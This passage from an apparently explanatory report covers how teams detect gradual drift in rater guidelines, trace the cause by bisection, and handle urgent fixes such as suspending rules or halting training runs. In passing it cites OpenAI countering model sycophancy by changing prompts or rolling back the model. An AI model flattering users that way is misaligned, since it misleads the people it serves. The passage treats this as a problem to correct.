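The remedy is to compare the current edition with a fixed baseline as well as the previous edition. A suitable baseline is the edition used for the last model that went through the full set of tests. Every quarter, one group of raters labels 1,000 items under the current text, and a control group labels 1,000 comparable items under the baseline text. If the difference between the two groups' labels exceeds a preset limit, the accumulated edits count as one Tier 3 change.

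This takes 67 hours a quarter, or about 270 a year, and the control group has to learn an outdated text. When the change exceeds the limit, finding the cause takes more time. A team can use bisection, a method from software. The team tests the edition halfway between the two, sees which half contains most of the change, and repeats. With 17 edits in a quarter, that takes up to five rounds of 33 hours each. Bisection works when one or two edits caused most of the change. If the change is spread evenly across the edits, no single edit is responsible, and the approvers have to decide whether to accept the total change.

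The same comparison is useful for reading policies. Anthropic promises to record how each version of its scaling policy differs from the one before. A reader could follow the four updates from version 3.0 (February 2026) to version 3.4 (July 2026), but comparing those two texts directly is a better check on gradual change.

### When a fix can't wait

A guideline edit is rarely the fastest way to stop harm, though urgency is a common reason for skipping tests. Changing the system prompt or restoring the previous model takes effect much sooner, and OpenAI used both measures against sycophancy. Either one can protect users while the team runs the tests required for the guideline edit's tier.

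A faulty rule can keep producing bad labels in the meantime, so the emergency power should let someone suspend a rule or set labels aside, but not introduce a new preference. If 100 raters each label 30 items an hour for eight hours a day, and 1% of the items concern the affected topic, the team sets aside 240 labels a day. Over five working days, that is 1,200 labels, or 40 hours of paid work. The suspension shouldn't lapse automatically, because that would bring the faulty rule back. If nobody has reviewed the suspension after five days, the team can stop collecting labels on the topic until someone does.

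An LLM judge's rubric is more pressing, since the judge may be using it to score answers in a training run at that moment. The team can stop the run. OpenAI can halt model output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. That mechanism is meant for safety emergencies, not bad rubrics, but it shows that stopping can be quick. The team can then restore the last tested rubric and resume from a copy of the model saved before the bad scores began. Doing so leaves hardware idle and loses some training, so there will be pressure to swap in an untested rubric and carry on.

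Temporary fixes also tend to stay. Once a line in the system prompt hides the problem, the product passes its tests and fixing the faulty guideline seems less urgent. A team can guard against this by giving the prompt line an owner and a review date, and by testing the model with and without it until the underlying behavior is fixed. Testing both ways doubles the test runs for that behavior.
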